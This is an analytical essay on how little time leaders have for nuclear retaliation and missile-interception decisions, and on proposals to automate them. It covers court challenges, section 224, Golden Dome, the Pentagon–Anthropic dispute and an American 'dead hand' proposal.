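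This goes too far as a description of the formal procedure, since no duty officer may order a launch and the President may reject the advice. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, from the same period, shows how easily critics confused relying on machines with letting them decide. It describes launch on warning as leaving the decision entirely to machines, then adds that the usual version would let the President or a deputy answer "yes" or "no". That answer is still a decision, and a "no" would prevent the war. York's argument is better read as a claim about who judges the evidence. The President can refuse to launch, but his belief about whether an attack is under way depends on the officers and computers below him.

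### Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a Londoner who worked as a computer manager at Stanford University, took a version of this argument to court on 29 February 1984, when he filed a complaint against Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense. The American deployment of cruise missiles in his home town had prompted him to act, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility supported him. Neumann (1985) reprints the main part of the complaint in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an early online digest.

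Johnson asked the court to declare launch on warning unconstitutional in peacetime. He defined it as any procedure for launching non-recallable missiles in response to an electronic warning before anyone has conclusively confirmed that hostilities have begun. He argued that the response time was too short for "competent judgment by the President or by his agents". A computer error could therefore start a war, taking away both Congress's power to declare war and the President's power to command the armed forces. A second count relied on the duty under the United Nations Charter to settle disputes peacefully.

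The district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and three appeal judges heard it a year later. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded that Congress could cure the first objection by approving the policy, but said it could not cure the second, because the President would still have delegated his discretion to a computer. She also accepted that interceptors, even those of the "Star Wars" programme, were outside the complaint, which concerned only retaliatory missiles.

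John Penrose, for the government, said that the issue was whether the courts should decide on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision". He argued that it was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. When he suggested that a nuclear launch might count as a limited military action because it would be limited in time, a judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

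As one judge described Johnson's theory, if a computer will decide whether to strike, installing the system is already a decision to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions, and the President has made that decision without Congress. Penrose answered that Congress was paying for the system, but the judge pointed out that funding something does not legally amount to approving it. The bench also had sympathy for the government's side. A judge asked whether the Constitution would have required Congress to meet while foreign bombers were overhead, and suggested that the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack (Ninth Circuit).

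In November 1985 the appeal court upheld the dismissal, but for a different reason. The district court had called the matter political. The appeal judges said there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning, and that federal courts do not give advisory opinions (Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985)). This was a weakness in the case, since Brisson had wavered at the hearing over whether the system existed yet or was only a threat. It was also hard to avoid, because Reagan's directive deliberately kept Soviet planners uncertain about launch on warning, and a computer manager in California could hardly prove that the government had adopted a policy it was keeping ambiguous.

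The same court considered another challenge to launch on warning in 1988. Judge Beezer's opinion describes it as part of American "strategic defense policy", so a court was using the film's phrase for retaliation three years before *Terminator 2*. This case did not end the policy either, and the courts never ruled on Johnson's central claim that a choice made in a few minutes on a computer's evidence is no longer the President's.

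The claim is hard to accept in full. The judge's version describes an automatic system, but a launch is not automatic as long as the President can say no. Johnson's argument about competent judgement was stronger, because the President needs time and independent information to use his authority well, and the timetable gives him little of either.

### Trusting the machine

People with only a few minutes to decide may accept what a computer display shows if it indicates high confidence. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that users of a warning system might defer to it in a crisis instead of using their own judgement, especially if they cannot see how it reaches its conclusions. Klare quotes a 2018 study in which RAND, a research organisation,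 expected commanders to treat an AI system's suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and checked whether they changed their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

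The participants were members of the public whose mistakes in identifying aircraft could not start a war, so the experiment cannot show how often a warning officer would accept a false alarm. The pattern is still worrying when applied to a President. Warning crews can learn how their equipment fails by working with it every day, but a President is more likely to belong to the middle group, having had a briefing or two about how good the system is. He also sees an officer's statement of confidence rather than the raw data, so if officers trust the system too much, he receives their judgement as expert opinion.

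Training can help or hinder a crew. Blair describes the reaction to an apparent attack as performing a prepared script in which everyone expects the President to authorise a response. A crew that rehearses this script often will be quick, but may get little practice in saying that the screen is wrong.

Klare says that machines, unlike Petrov, are incapable of such doubts, which is only partly right. An engineer could easily write a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, and a program can report low confidence in its own result. But somebody has to think of the right doubt beforehand, or the program has to learn it from examples. Petrov knew that the system was new, so he had a reason to distrust it as a whole. When a program assesses its own warnings, any errors in its data also affect the assessment.

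### Adding AI

Human operators still interpret the output of automated warning systems, but several projects would give software more of this work. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced plans for AI to combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes both projects.

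AI may also enter nuclear command through systems built for conventional war. The Pentagon is developing a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which collects sensor data from all the military services and may later recommend responses. General John Hyten said in 2020 that this network and nuclear command were "intertwined", though some nuclear parts would have to stay separate (Klare). An AI summary of a conventional battle could then affect how officers interpret a nuclear warning, even if no AI processed data from the nuclear sensors.

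Supporters argue that this automation would give leaders more time. Software can process far more data in three minutes than a crew can, and can compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. It might also detect malfunctioning equipment, which matters because, as Agahi notes, technical failures caused several past alarms. A program that had flagged the faulty chip in June 1980 would have spared 116 bomber crews a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues, who also warn of automation's risks, agree that well-designed systems could reduce accidents and give leaders longer to think.

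Even if AI cut the first assessment from three minutes to nothing, the President would gain three minutes at most. This would matter a great deal in the submarine case, where he has about six. It would matter less with an intercontinental missile, because much of the delay comes from waiting for the missiles to rise into the radars' view, which software cannot speed up. Missile defence in the boost phase has even tighter limits. The benefit also depends on whether commanders give the extra minutes to the President, use them for more checks, or plan for a faster launch.

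Filtering out most false alarms would be an improvement, because there would be far fewer chances to start a war by accident, but it would also make crews less ready to doubt the alarms that remained. Suppose software had removed 99 out of every 100 of the serious false alarms of 1979 and 1980. There would then be one about every 30 years. With the same one-in-100 chance of a real attack each year, an alarm that got through would still be false about three times in four. But hardly anyone on duty would ever have seen a serious false alarm, and everyone would know how rarely the software made mistakes.

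Critics worry more about software that judges intentions or recommends responses. A launch has physical features that engineers can measure, and thousands of past launches provide examples. Nobody has comparable data on preparations for a nuclear first strike, because no nuclear power has ever launched one against another. Klare gives the example of a sudden troop movement, which might be a routine rotation or the start of an attack. Analysts interpret such a movement partly through their sense of the political moment. If software also draws up the President's list of options, it may leave out the one he would have chosen, such as waiting. An adversary could also try to fool the software. Horowitz and colleagues note that carefully altered data can make neural networks misidentify things with high confidence, and in 2019 they knew of no complete fix.

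Agahi sees a warning in the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The American military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and find targets. It remains unclear how much the AI contributed to the mistake, and Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had not released its findings. The case at least shows that a person's approval cannot make up for bad information if nobody has time to check it.

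Some officials hope to gain time by predicting a launch before it happens. The Pentagon calls acting at this stage "left of launch", a term that covers cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Its system made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were correct. The company also says that it once calmed a flare-up between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear preparation it might have seemed.

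That example shows how better intelligence could prevent a war. But the overall score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on nuclear launches, which are so rare that a program could be right nearly every time by always predicting that none will happen. The useful figure would be how often the attacks it predicts happen, and there are no nuclear attacks from which to calculate it. A President who received such a prediction might have hours to think instead of minutes. But radar couldn't confirm the prediction before a missile was in the air, and advisers might urge him to strike first.

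## Shooting down missiles at launch: the Strategic Defense Initiative and Golden Dome

Shooting down missiles can leave people even less time to decide than retaliation does. A President who considers launching on warning has perhaps six minutes. A defence that aims at missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning, has to fire about a minute after the launch. Nobody could brief a President that fast, and an officer at a console could do little more than approve the computer's choice. Some people who would never let a machine retaliate are still willing to let one intercept, because an interceptor destroys a rocket rather than a city.

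### Why shoot so early

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. A warhead on its way from North Korea to the United States then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives these times. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that now defends the continental United States, aims interceptors based in Alaska and California at the coasting warheads.

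Waiting until the warheads are coasting gives the defenders more time but also many more targets. A 1980s article in the files of the Reagan Library (2025) said that in a full Soviet attack, each missile could release up to ten warheads after its engines stopped, so the defenders might face 20,000 warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. Hitting a missile in the boost phase would destroy all its warheads at once, but the defence would have to start work "literally within seconds".

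### How many seconds are left

The American Physical Society works out the timing for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner. The times below are for interceptors in orbit and are measured from the missile's launch.

| Event | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch with confidence | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
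| Computers know the path well enough to aim | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Last useful moment to hit the missile | 285 seconds | 165 seconds |
| Engines burn out | 289 seconds | about 170 seconds |
| **Left for the decision and the interceptor's flight** | **220 seconds** | **120 seconds** |

These figures understate the difficulty for the defence, which would have to hit either missile ten seconds earlier to protect cities in the northern United States, and 20 to 25 seconds earlier to protect Alaska.

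The time left to decide is the time in the last row minus the interceptor's flight time. For a Hwasong-15, this leaves 30 seconds if the nearest interceptor needs 190 seconds to reach the missile, and none if it needs 220. A country can gain time to decide by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. Even a small attack requires thousands of them, because each interceptor circles the Earth and spends little time within reach of North Korea.

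| Attack | Interceptors needed with no time to decide | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s in quick succession | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s in quick succession | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A rough formula shows why the price rises so steeply. An interceptor covers a circle whose radius grows with its flight time, and the number needed falls as the area of the circle grows. Let *T* be the time in the last row of the timetable and *d* the time spent deciding, both in seconds. The number of interceptors needed is then roughly proportional to

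1 / (*T* − *d* − 20)².

The 20 in the formula allows for the distance an interceptor loses while accelerating. By the formula, taking 30 seconds to decide multiplies the number of interceptors needed by about 1.4 for the Hwasong-15 and by 2 for the Hwasong-18, close to the panel's own results. Taking a minute would double the number for the Hwasong-15 and multiply it by six for the Hwasong-18. If the decision took 100 seconds, no number of interceptors would be enough against a Hwasong-18.

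The panel estimates that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. At that price per interceptor, the extra 1,500 needed for 30 seconds of decision time against ten Hwasong-15s would cost $27 billion to $49 billion. The estimate uses older prices, and cheaper commercial launches could cut the cost by a factor of ten or more if the military can use them. Even then, an attacker could use up the extra interceptors by building a few more missiles at about $20 million each.

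Interceptors on ships or drones would be fewer and cheaper, but they would have even less time to spare. The ships or drones would have to stay 100 to 200 kilometres offshore to be safe from North Korean air defences, and their interceptors would be chasing a missile flying away from them over China. If a Hwasong-18 took off from the north of North Korea, an interceptor with a speed of five kilometres per second could not protect Boston even if it were fired at once. It might protect Los Angeles if fired from within a very small area of sea or sky, but 30 seconds of decision time would shorten its reach by about 135 kilometres and eliminate that area.

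Thirty seconds is also very little time for a human decision. Warning crews may need three minutes for a first assessment, by which time a Hwasong-18 has burnt out, and even the shortest briefing for the President would use up the 30 seconds. The panel defines "decision time" as any time spent checking whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another kind of missile or a deliberate deception, and whether the defence is working properly. A computer could also use those seconds, probably better than an officer who had only just looked at the screen.

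Better sensors and machine learning might recover some time, but the panel says nobody has yet quantified how much. The programme's managers would then have to choose between giving an officer the extra seconds and using them to buy fewer interceptors.

### Senators ask about the President

After Reagan called for a missile shield in March 1983, an expert group called the Defensive Technologies Study Team examined how to build one. The Reagan Library's copy of its report contains a preliminary concept for each phase of a missile's flight, beginning with the boost phase. General James Abrahamson took over the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in April 1984. According to MPR's *Minnesota Meeting* (1984), he was a former test pilot who had been running the space shuttle project.

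At a Senate hearing that month, officials acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to fire too quickly for the President to take part. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he certainly had not. Senator Joseph Biden, worried that an error might provoke a Soviet launch, began to describe a case in which the President made a mistake. Robert Cooper, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, interrupted to suggest that technology might make such a mistake impossible. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

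Cooper's answer did not address Biden's worry about what would happen if the machine was wrong. To prevent the President from making a mistake, it would have to be more reliable than he was at detecting an attack. Reagan was left out of the decision because the boost phase was too short for him to make it, not because anyone at the hearing wanted to take power away from him. The Defensive Technologies Study's volume on battle management had already concluded that a credible defence would need some automation in the decision to commit weapons.

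The best-known critic of the software was David Parnas, a computer scientist who joined an SDI advisory panel on computing in 1985 and resigned within weeks. Parnas argued that nobody could have good reason to trust the program. Its programmers would have to guess at the enemy's tactics, could not test it in a real attack, and could not fix it during a battle that lasted half an hour. Large programs usually become reliable because people use them for years and correct the errors they find, but this one might have to work the first time it was used. The rest of the panel thought the software feasible if the designers divided the defence into parts that could fight with little coordination. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came closer to Parnas's view and saw a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a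 war.

Parnas was mainly concerned about a shield that fails during an attack, and Biden about a shield that fires when there is no attack. In peacetime, engineers can learn much more about the risk of false firing than about how the shield would perform in a full-scale attack. They could run the system for years with its weapons disconnected, let it watch every satellite launch and missile test in the world, and count how often it would have fired. This would not show how the software behaves in a crisis or against an enemy trying to fool it.

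### Section 224

In 1987, four years before *Terminator 2*, Congress prohibited the removal of human decisions from one part of strategic defence, shooting down ballistic missiles soon after launch. Section 224 of that year's defence authorisation act, which became law on 4 December, bars every federal agency from planning, funding or otherwise supporting certain command systems for defence against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. (In the post-boost phase, the main engines have stopped and the missile is releasing its warheads.) The ban covers any system that could start damaging or lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* reprints the one-sentence section under a heading about SDI architecture and human decision making.

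Parts of the wording are strict. An "affirmative" decision requires someone to say yes, so a system that fires unless an officer objects within ten seconds would not qualify. The ban also covers development, so an agency may not build a fully automatic system even if it promises never to use it that way.

But the law does not mention the President. An "appropriate level of authority" might be the President, a four-star general or a captain at a console. The law also does not specify when that person must decide. Suppose a colonel switches the system on at the start of a crisis, and three days later it automatically destroys a missile. The colonel made an affirmative decision, and if the President had given colonels that power, the level of authority was presumably appropriate. But nobody approved that particular shot, so there was no human in the loop in the usual sense.

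The law can also be read more strictly. It requires a decision to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire", and a colonel who switches the system on in advance has not directed fire at anything. This reading is more natural, since somebody switches on every machine and a rule satisfied by that would forbid very little. But it would rule out most of the boost-phase defences in the panel's tables, including every constellation whose design leaves no time for a decision. Congress was still paying for research on such defences in 1987 and is unlikely to have meant to end it this way. It may have chosen vague words because its members did not agree on how much automation to allow.

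The courts may never settle the question. Clifford Johnson failed to get a ruling on launch on warning because he could not show that the government had adopted it. Someone who sued over section 224 would have similar trouble proving how a secret command system works.

Section 224 still seems to be in force. An edition of the U.S. Code with amendments up to December 2024 lists it and records no repeal, although the editors now summarise it instead of printing it in full. Congress kept section 224 when it repealed two other SDI-era limits on deploying missile defences in 1996, and again when it repealed a batch of older missile-defence provisions in December 2024. The sentence does not name the SDI, so unless a later act has changed it, it also applies to Golden Dome.

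### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025. The previous month, Congress had restated the policy of relying on nuclear deterrence against the larger and more sophisticated missile forces of near-peer countries, according to the U.S. Code. Trump's order went further, calling for a defence against attacks by China and Russia. Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* describes a plan with four layers of interceptors, three on land and one in space. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*.

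The layer in space is the one that strains human control, and it may never be built. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that by May 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, was describing orbiting interceptors only as a possibility. Twelve companies are competing to build them, with prototype contracts worth $3.2 billion. In August they passed the first of four tests, which covered designs and components. Guetlein will decide on production only after the fourth test, and only if the interceptors are affordable in large numbers. Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026) adds that the Space Force wants to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, but that under the competition's rules the first attempts to hit a target will be in June 2029.

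The test of affordability could work against human control. A constellation is cheapest when it allows no time for a decision, because each second an officer has to decide requires more interceptors. A company that wants its design to look affordable therefore has a strong incentive to assume that the system will fire immediately. The physicists' panel calculated the effect of decision time for ten North Korean missiles but did not attempt the calculation for China or Russia, whose forces are larger and more sophisticated.

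Section 224 would cover only part of the space layer. The companies are working on interceptors for missiles still in the atmosphere, missiles that have just left it, and warheads halfway through their flight. The law does not apply to interceptors of this last kind, so the Pentagon could legally automate them completely.

Officials have talked about automation mostly in general terms. In February 2026 Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said that AI and autonomy would "play a larger role" and change how the military uses its weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). Guetlein was more specific in August, saying that Golden Dome needs AI to combine data from many sensors, choose an interceptor for each threat and check whether it hit. He also wants operators to be able to set the level of automation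 "from none to fully automated", and expects them to use more of it as the fighting speeds up. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) compares this setting to a dial.

Guetlein was describing the whole system, which also includes ground-based defences such as Patriot that section 224 does not cover. But if the dial also controlled boost-phase interceptors, its last setting would raise the same legal problem as the colonel's switch. On the strict reading, an agency may not even develop a command system with that setting. On the loose reading, turning the dial is the human decision that the law requires. Guetlein said the "warfighter" would choose the setting, by which he seems to have meant a military commander, not the President.

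In August 2025 Dan Wald, the director of AI at Booz Allen Hamilton (one of the twelve competing companies), proposed another option: moving the human from "in the loop" to a supervisory role. The system would act without waiting for approval, but a person would watch it and could intervene. Defense One (2025), which reported the proposal, noted that officials had given no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice.

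A supervisor might have more time than the panel's timeline suggests. Computers need only 15 to 20 seconds after detecting a missile to work out where to aim, which is too short for anyone to understand what is happening. But the interceptor then flies for up to two minutes against a Hwasong-18, or more than three and a half against a Hwasong-15. If the designers let an officer call it off in flight, he could use that time to catch a mistake without reducing the interceptor's reach. Minuteman crews can similarly cancel a launch that another crew has started. However, an enemy might learn to send the cancel command, and other countries might see the interceptors fire before anybody called them off. The arrangement would also fail the legal test, which requires an affirmative decision and not just a chance to cancel.

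### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon was negotiating with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's AI system, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles on their way to the United States.

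Accounts of the conversation differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates it to early December and describes an attack with hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) places it in January and describes a single intercontinental missile. In both, people on the government's side recall Amodei answering that the Pentagon could contact the company and sort it out. That answer would have been unreasonable, given the short time available for an interception. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence.

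Michael's account supports the company on the main point. In a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said he gave Anthropic a scenario in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. The company offered an exception for that case, he said, and then another for drone swarms. He objected to the idea of exceptions because he could not predict every way the military might use AI over the next 20 years. Exactly what Amodei said is unclear, but both sides apparently accepted that AI could help to shoot down missiles. They disagreed about whether the company could limit other uses.

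The Pentagon then insisted that AI companies allow "all lawful" uses, and when Anthropic refused, it declared the company a supply chain risk. If a company accepted those terms for a system covered by section 224, the law would be the main limit left on automation, so the section's meaning would matter more. The Pentagon's promise to keep a human in the loop would not apply, because it concerns decisions to use nuclear weapons and these interceptors are not nuclear.

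According to SecurityWeek, Michael also found automation acceptable here because the shooting would take place in space and the target would be "something that's trying to get you". He considered the risk low even though an operator might be unable to tell by eye what he was shooting at.

### What a mistaken shot could cost

Michael's view has a lot of merit. A mistaken interception usually wastes an interceptor and perhaps destroys somebody's rocket, while a mistaken retaliation kills millions of people. During a real attack, delaying an interception may lose a city that could have been saved. But retaliating quickly saves nobody unless it destroys weapons that the enemy has not yet fired, and submarines would let a leader retaliate later anyway.

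The difference shows up in how sure each ought to be before firing. Let *q* be the probability that a rocket is part of an attack, *B* the benefit of firing if it is, and *C* the harm of firing if it is not. Firing makes sense if

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the loss of one city counts as 1 and an interceptor works half the time, *B* is 0.5. If destroying a harmless rocket is a hundredth as bad as losing a city, *C* is 0.01, and the defence should fire when the probability of an attack is only 2 per cent. The impatient leader in the earlier calculation about Perimeter needed to be 93 per cent sure before he launched. With the threshold for interception so low, a human check looks like a waste of time.

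If a mistaken interception has one chance in 100 of starting a nuclear war, and the war would be 100 times as bad as losing a city, *C* rises to 1.01 and the defence should not fire until it is 67 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for automatic interception depends almost entirely on how likely a mistaken shot is to start a war. A mistaken shot could do so in several ways.

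The most obvious problem is that a boost-phase defence against North Korea would have to fire several interceptors, and perhaps dozens, over Chinese territory. Many of the missiles would be hundreds of kilometres inside China when the defence hit them. The interceptors might start in space, as Michael says, but those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The American Physical Society warns that firing such a system by mistake could have very serious consequences.

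If an American computer mistakenly launched dozens of interceptors from their platforms, Chinese or Russian officers might also misunderstand what they saw. An interceptor that can hit a missile can also destroy a satellite, and the panel thinks some could reach even the highest orbits, where countries keep important military satellites. The officers could reasonably fear for their warning satellites, which an enemy might attack just before a first strike. Their leaders would then face the time pressure of launch on warning.

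When Michael says "something that's trying to get you", he assumes that the defence has identified its target correctly. A rocket in the boost phase could be carrying a satellite, a test warhead or astronauts, and the defence would have to distinguish it from an attack using data from the first minute of its flight. Countries launch a few hundred rockets into space a year. If a permanently active system watched 300 launches a year and misjudged one in 1,000, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every three years. It could make far fewer mistakes in quiet times, since most launches leave from known sites and many countries announce them. An enemy could also provoke a mistake by firing cheap decoy rockets, either to use up the interceptors or to make the United States look like the attacker.

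A correct interception can be dangerous too. If the interceptor breaks the missile but leaves the warhead intact, the warhead could fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. The panel considers this less serious than it sounds, because a nuclear war would already have begun and the warhead would probably land where few people live, though the government of the country it hit might disagree.

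Automatic interception could also affect the decision to retaliate. The shield and the warning system would share some satellites, so a false alarm from them could set off both. The President might then join the emergency conference, hear that American interceptors were already firing, and take this as confirmation of the attack, even though the interceptors had fired on the same false data. Two independent sensors are supposed to protect him from a false alarm, but he could count the interceptors as another sensor when only one had reported an attack. Officers could guard against this by telling him which data the interceptors had used, but they would have to remember to do so with only a few minutes left to decide.

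Some objections to missile shields apply equally whether people or machines control them. China and Russia may build more missiles to overwhelm an American shield, or fear that the United States will strike first and rely on the shield to stop the missiles that survive.

The dangers that come from automation depend heavily on when the system is switched on. If it ran only during crises, for ten days a year, it would be on for about eight of the 300 launches. But a mistaken shot is far more likely to start a war in a crisis than on a quiet day, and a system that is usually off cannot stop a surprise attack. Soviet leaders faced a similar choice with Perimeter, though the stakes were higher because a mistake could have launched nuclear weapons.

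Nobody has time to decide carefully on each shot, but the President could take hours to decide whether to switch the system on, with advisers and intelligence to consult. He could also limit its use, for example to launches from North Korea or to the next three days. Section 224, read loosely, would let a much more junior officer make that decision instead.

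## The proposal for an American "dead hand" and the experiments that bear on it

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the President decide beforehand how to retaliate and leave a machine to carry out the choice, in case an attack left no time to decide. The United States has not adopted the idea. Researchers have since tested some of the reasoning around it by asking British voters and members of Parliament how they would react to a nuclear threat backed by a computer, and by putting language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers.

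### The case from shrinking time

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that newer weapons will shorten the half hour or less that a President has to respond to a missile attack. A hypersonic cruise missile, which is powered all the way to its target, might arrive six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer they quote. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile, then steers through the atmosphere and can hide its target until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar, and one Russian firm sells cruise missiles in a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Lowther and McGiffin fear that an enemy would use such weapons against command posts and communications links first, so that the President could not order retaliation.

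They consider three other remedies and find fault with each.

| Remedy | What it would take | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb the first strike, then retaliate | Missiles on trucks and trains in place of silos | Many Americans would die, the attack might kill the leadership, and the change would upset a modernisation plan already costing $494 billion over ten years |
| Strike first when intelligence reveals a coming attack | Better surveillance and a policy of pre-emption | Contrary to American values, though perhaps better than destruction |
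| Put the enemy under the same time pressure, to force arms control | Nuclear missiles near the enemy's borders and coasts | Fails if a single nuclear power refuses to negotiate |

Their fourth option is a command system based on AI, though they are less confident about it than their title suggests. They concede that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and that a program cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as one learned the board game Go. They say their main concern is that the country should face the problem, whichever remedy it picks.

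In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, doubted that the problem was new. He pointed out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile. Leaders would know less about where it would land, but they would have more time to move or decide. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast could reach Washington with little warning, as they already could in the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia built the new weapons mainly to get past missile defences, which is also what Putin has said.

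The six-minute figure fits O'Brien's argument better than Lowther and McGiffin's. At five times the speed of sound, a missile at high altitude covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to come from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the coast. A faster computer also helps only after a sensor has detected the missile, and several of the weapons on the list are worrying because they are hard to detect. If the sensors missed a missile, the machine could respond only after the explosion, as Perimeter does.

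### What the President would decide and what the machine would

The 2019 article divides the work between the President and the AI in two ways that do not quite agree. In one passage, the President decides in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the AI detects the attack, picks a response from the approved options and directs the forces. In another, the system "itself would determine the response based on its own assessment", which Lowther and McGiffin present as the main difference from Perimeter. In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two men wanted to give AI control over the launch button.

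About five years later, they set out the arrangement more carefully in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In peacetime, after the election, the President would review with advisers the ways an enemy might strike first and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than the present equipment and show the President whichever of his earlier choices best fitted the attack. He would then decide, as he does now. In automatic mode, the system would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest match and authorise the response. The President could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy that he had done so.

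Manual mode would keep everyone in the decision who is there now. It would also correct a weakness, because presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time during an attack. A President who had spent a day thinking it through would probably choose better in six minutes than one who had not. But he might simply accept the option on the screen, because people readily defer to machines.

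In automatic mode, the President exercises no further judgement once he turns the switch. He has still chosen the response, as has a British prime minister who writes "retaliate" in a sealed letter. But the machine determines whether an attack is happening and which scenario it most resembles, with no human in the loop, and nobody asks whether the President still wants the response he picked months or years earlier. Lowther and McGiffin say their approach avoids giving AI the authority to make decisions. That is true of the list of responses, but the machine decides whether to respond and which response to use.

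The program's response depends largely on how it finds the closest match. Suppose the scenarios differ only by attacker (Russia, China, North Korea or unknown), size (one missile, a few or hundreds), target (silos, cities, command posts or allies) and whether the attack follows a crisis. That makes 96 combinations, and a President who gave each one 15 minutes would need 24 hours. The list would still have no entry for a missile fired by a rogue crew, or for an attack that the responsible government insisted by telephone was an accident. Podvig thinks that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single explosion. A matching program could hold back only if the President had thought of that case.

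Neither article proposes removing the launch crews, so the plan is the reverse of McKittrick's in *WarGames*. The officers would still turn their keys, but the order might come from a computer. They probably could not tell, because the system would presumably send the same codes as a living president. Major Hering asked how a crew could know that an order came from a sane president, and under this plan the crew might not know whether a president had sent it.

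The American system's automatic mode would also act sooner than Perimeter, because it would respond to incoming weapons without waiting for an explosion. The description of this mode does not include a check that the President is dead or out of reach, so the system could launch on warning while he was alive and in touch with his forces. That would remove the wait that Yarynich valued in Perimeter. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin described Perimeter itself as automated, citing Hoffman's book, although Hoffman's account leaves the launch to officers in a bunker.

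### Errors, missing data and submarines

To guard against error, Lowther and McGiffin want several differently designed algorithms to assess the same data. The result would go further only if all of them agreed; otherwise, a person would have to step in. They compare the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. They also point out that American nuclear weapons have been in about three dozen accidents since 1950 without a nuclear explosion, thanks to redundant safety features.

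This works if the algorithms make their mistakes independently. Three programs that each misjudge one alarm in 100 would then all misjudge the same alarm only once in a million alarms. But they would share their data. If an upstream fault, like the faulty chip of June 1980, sends all three the same false attack in one alarm out of 1,000, they will be wrong together about a thousand times as often. The rule about disagreement is also a problem, because a system meant for moments when no human has time to decide would stop and call for a human just when the evidence was confusing, and after a successful strike on Washington there might be nobody to call.

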